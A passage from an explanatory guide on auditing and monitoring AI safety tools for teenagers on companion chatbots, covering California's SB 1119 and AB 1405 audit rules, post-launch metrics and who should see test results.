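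According to the text of California's SB 1119 on GovBuddy, auditors of companion chatbots must report whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. They must also describe the operator's protective measures and document how the operator tested them. The audit mainly checks the company's own work, and the law doesn't require auditors to send test messages. Audits take place every two years and before a major change that increases the risk to children.

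StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California is also creating a state registry of AI auditors. If the registry law, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027, a shorter version of SB 1119's audit section will apply, without the detailed rules on conflicts of interest. AB 1405 presumably covers such conflicts, but an approver should still ask who paid the auditor and what other work the auditor does for the company.

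None of these schemes certifies that a moderation tool catches the right messages and alerts the right adult. Methods for testing this are still in development. Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* announces work with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on transparent standards and validated methods for testing young people's safety. For now, an approver needs both certificates and tests of the tool itself.

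### What to monitor after launch

Approval should apply to one version of the tool, because a new model or a changed threshold can break safeguards that passed earlier tests. The operator should repeat the main tests after every significant update and at regular intervals in between. It should also replace some of the test messages each time, or its developers may improve the tool only on messages they already know.

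Real use will reveal some problems that testing missed. The operator should track how long alerts take, how many are wrong, how often teenagers contest labels, and how many teenagers turn the tool off. It should also check that deletion happens on time and investigate every security incident. A fall in contested labels may mean the classifier has improved or teenagers have given up complaining, so the operator should ask some of them.

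Missed crises are the hardest failures to count because they produce no record. The operator can estimate how many it misses by regularly sending test messages, and can learn about individual cases from families, schools and helplines. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require operators of companion chatbots that allow child users to let outsiders report safety incidents directly. California's Attorney General must set up a separate public complaints system by 2028. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must also test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

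Different people need different parts of the results:

- Teenagers should see every label and alert about themselves, and the outcome of any complaint.
- Guardians should see how often alerts are late, missing or wrong across the whole service, but nothing extra about their own child.
- Schools should receive only totals that can't identify a pupil, plus prompt notice of any fault that affects them.
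- The teenage advisory board should see the same totals as the company's managers, and be able to publish its own comments.
- Regulators and independent auditors should have access to the test methods and detailed results, with teenagers' messages removed unless a particular investigation needs them.

SB 1119 requires less public disclosure than this. Chatbot operators must post a high-level summary of each audit within 90 days, while the Attorney General receives a fuller summary and can request the report for cause. Reports submitted to the Attorney General are confidential. Companies can reasonably withhold details that would help people avoid a safeguard, but that reason doesn't apply to the share of alerts that arrive or the share that are wrong. Parents and schools need those figures to decide whether to rely on the tool.
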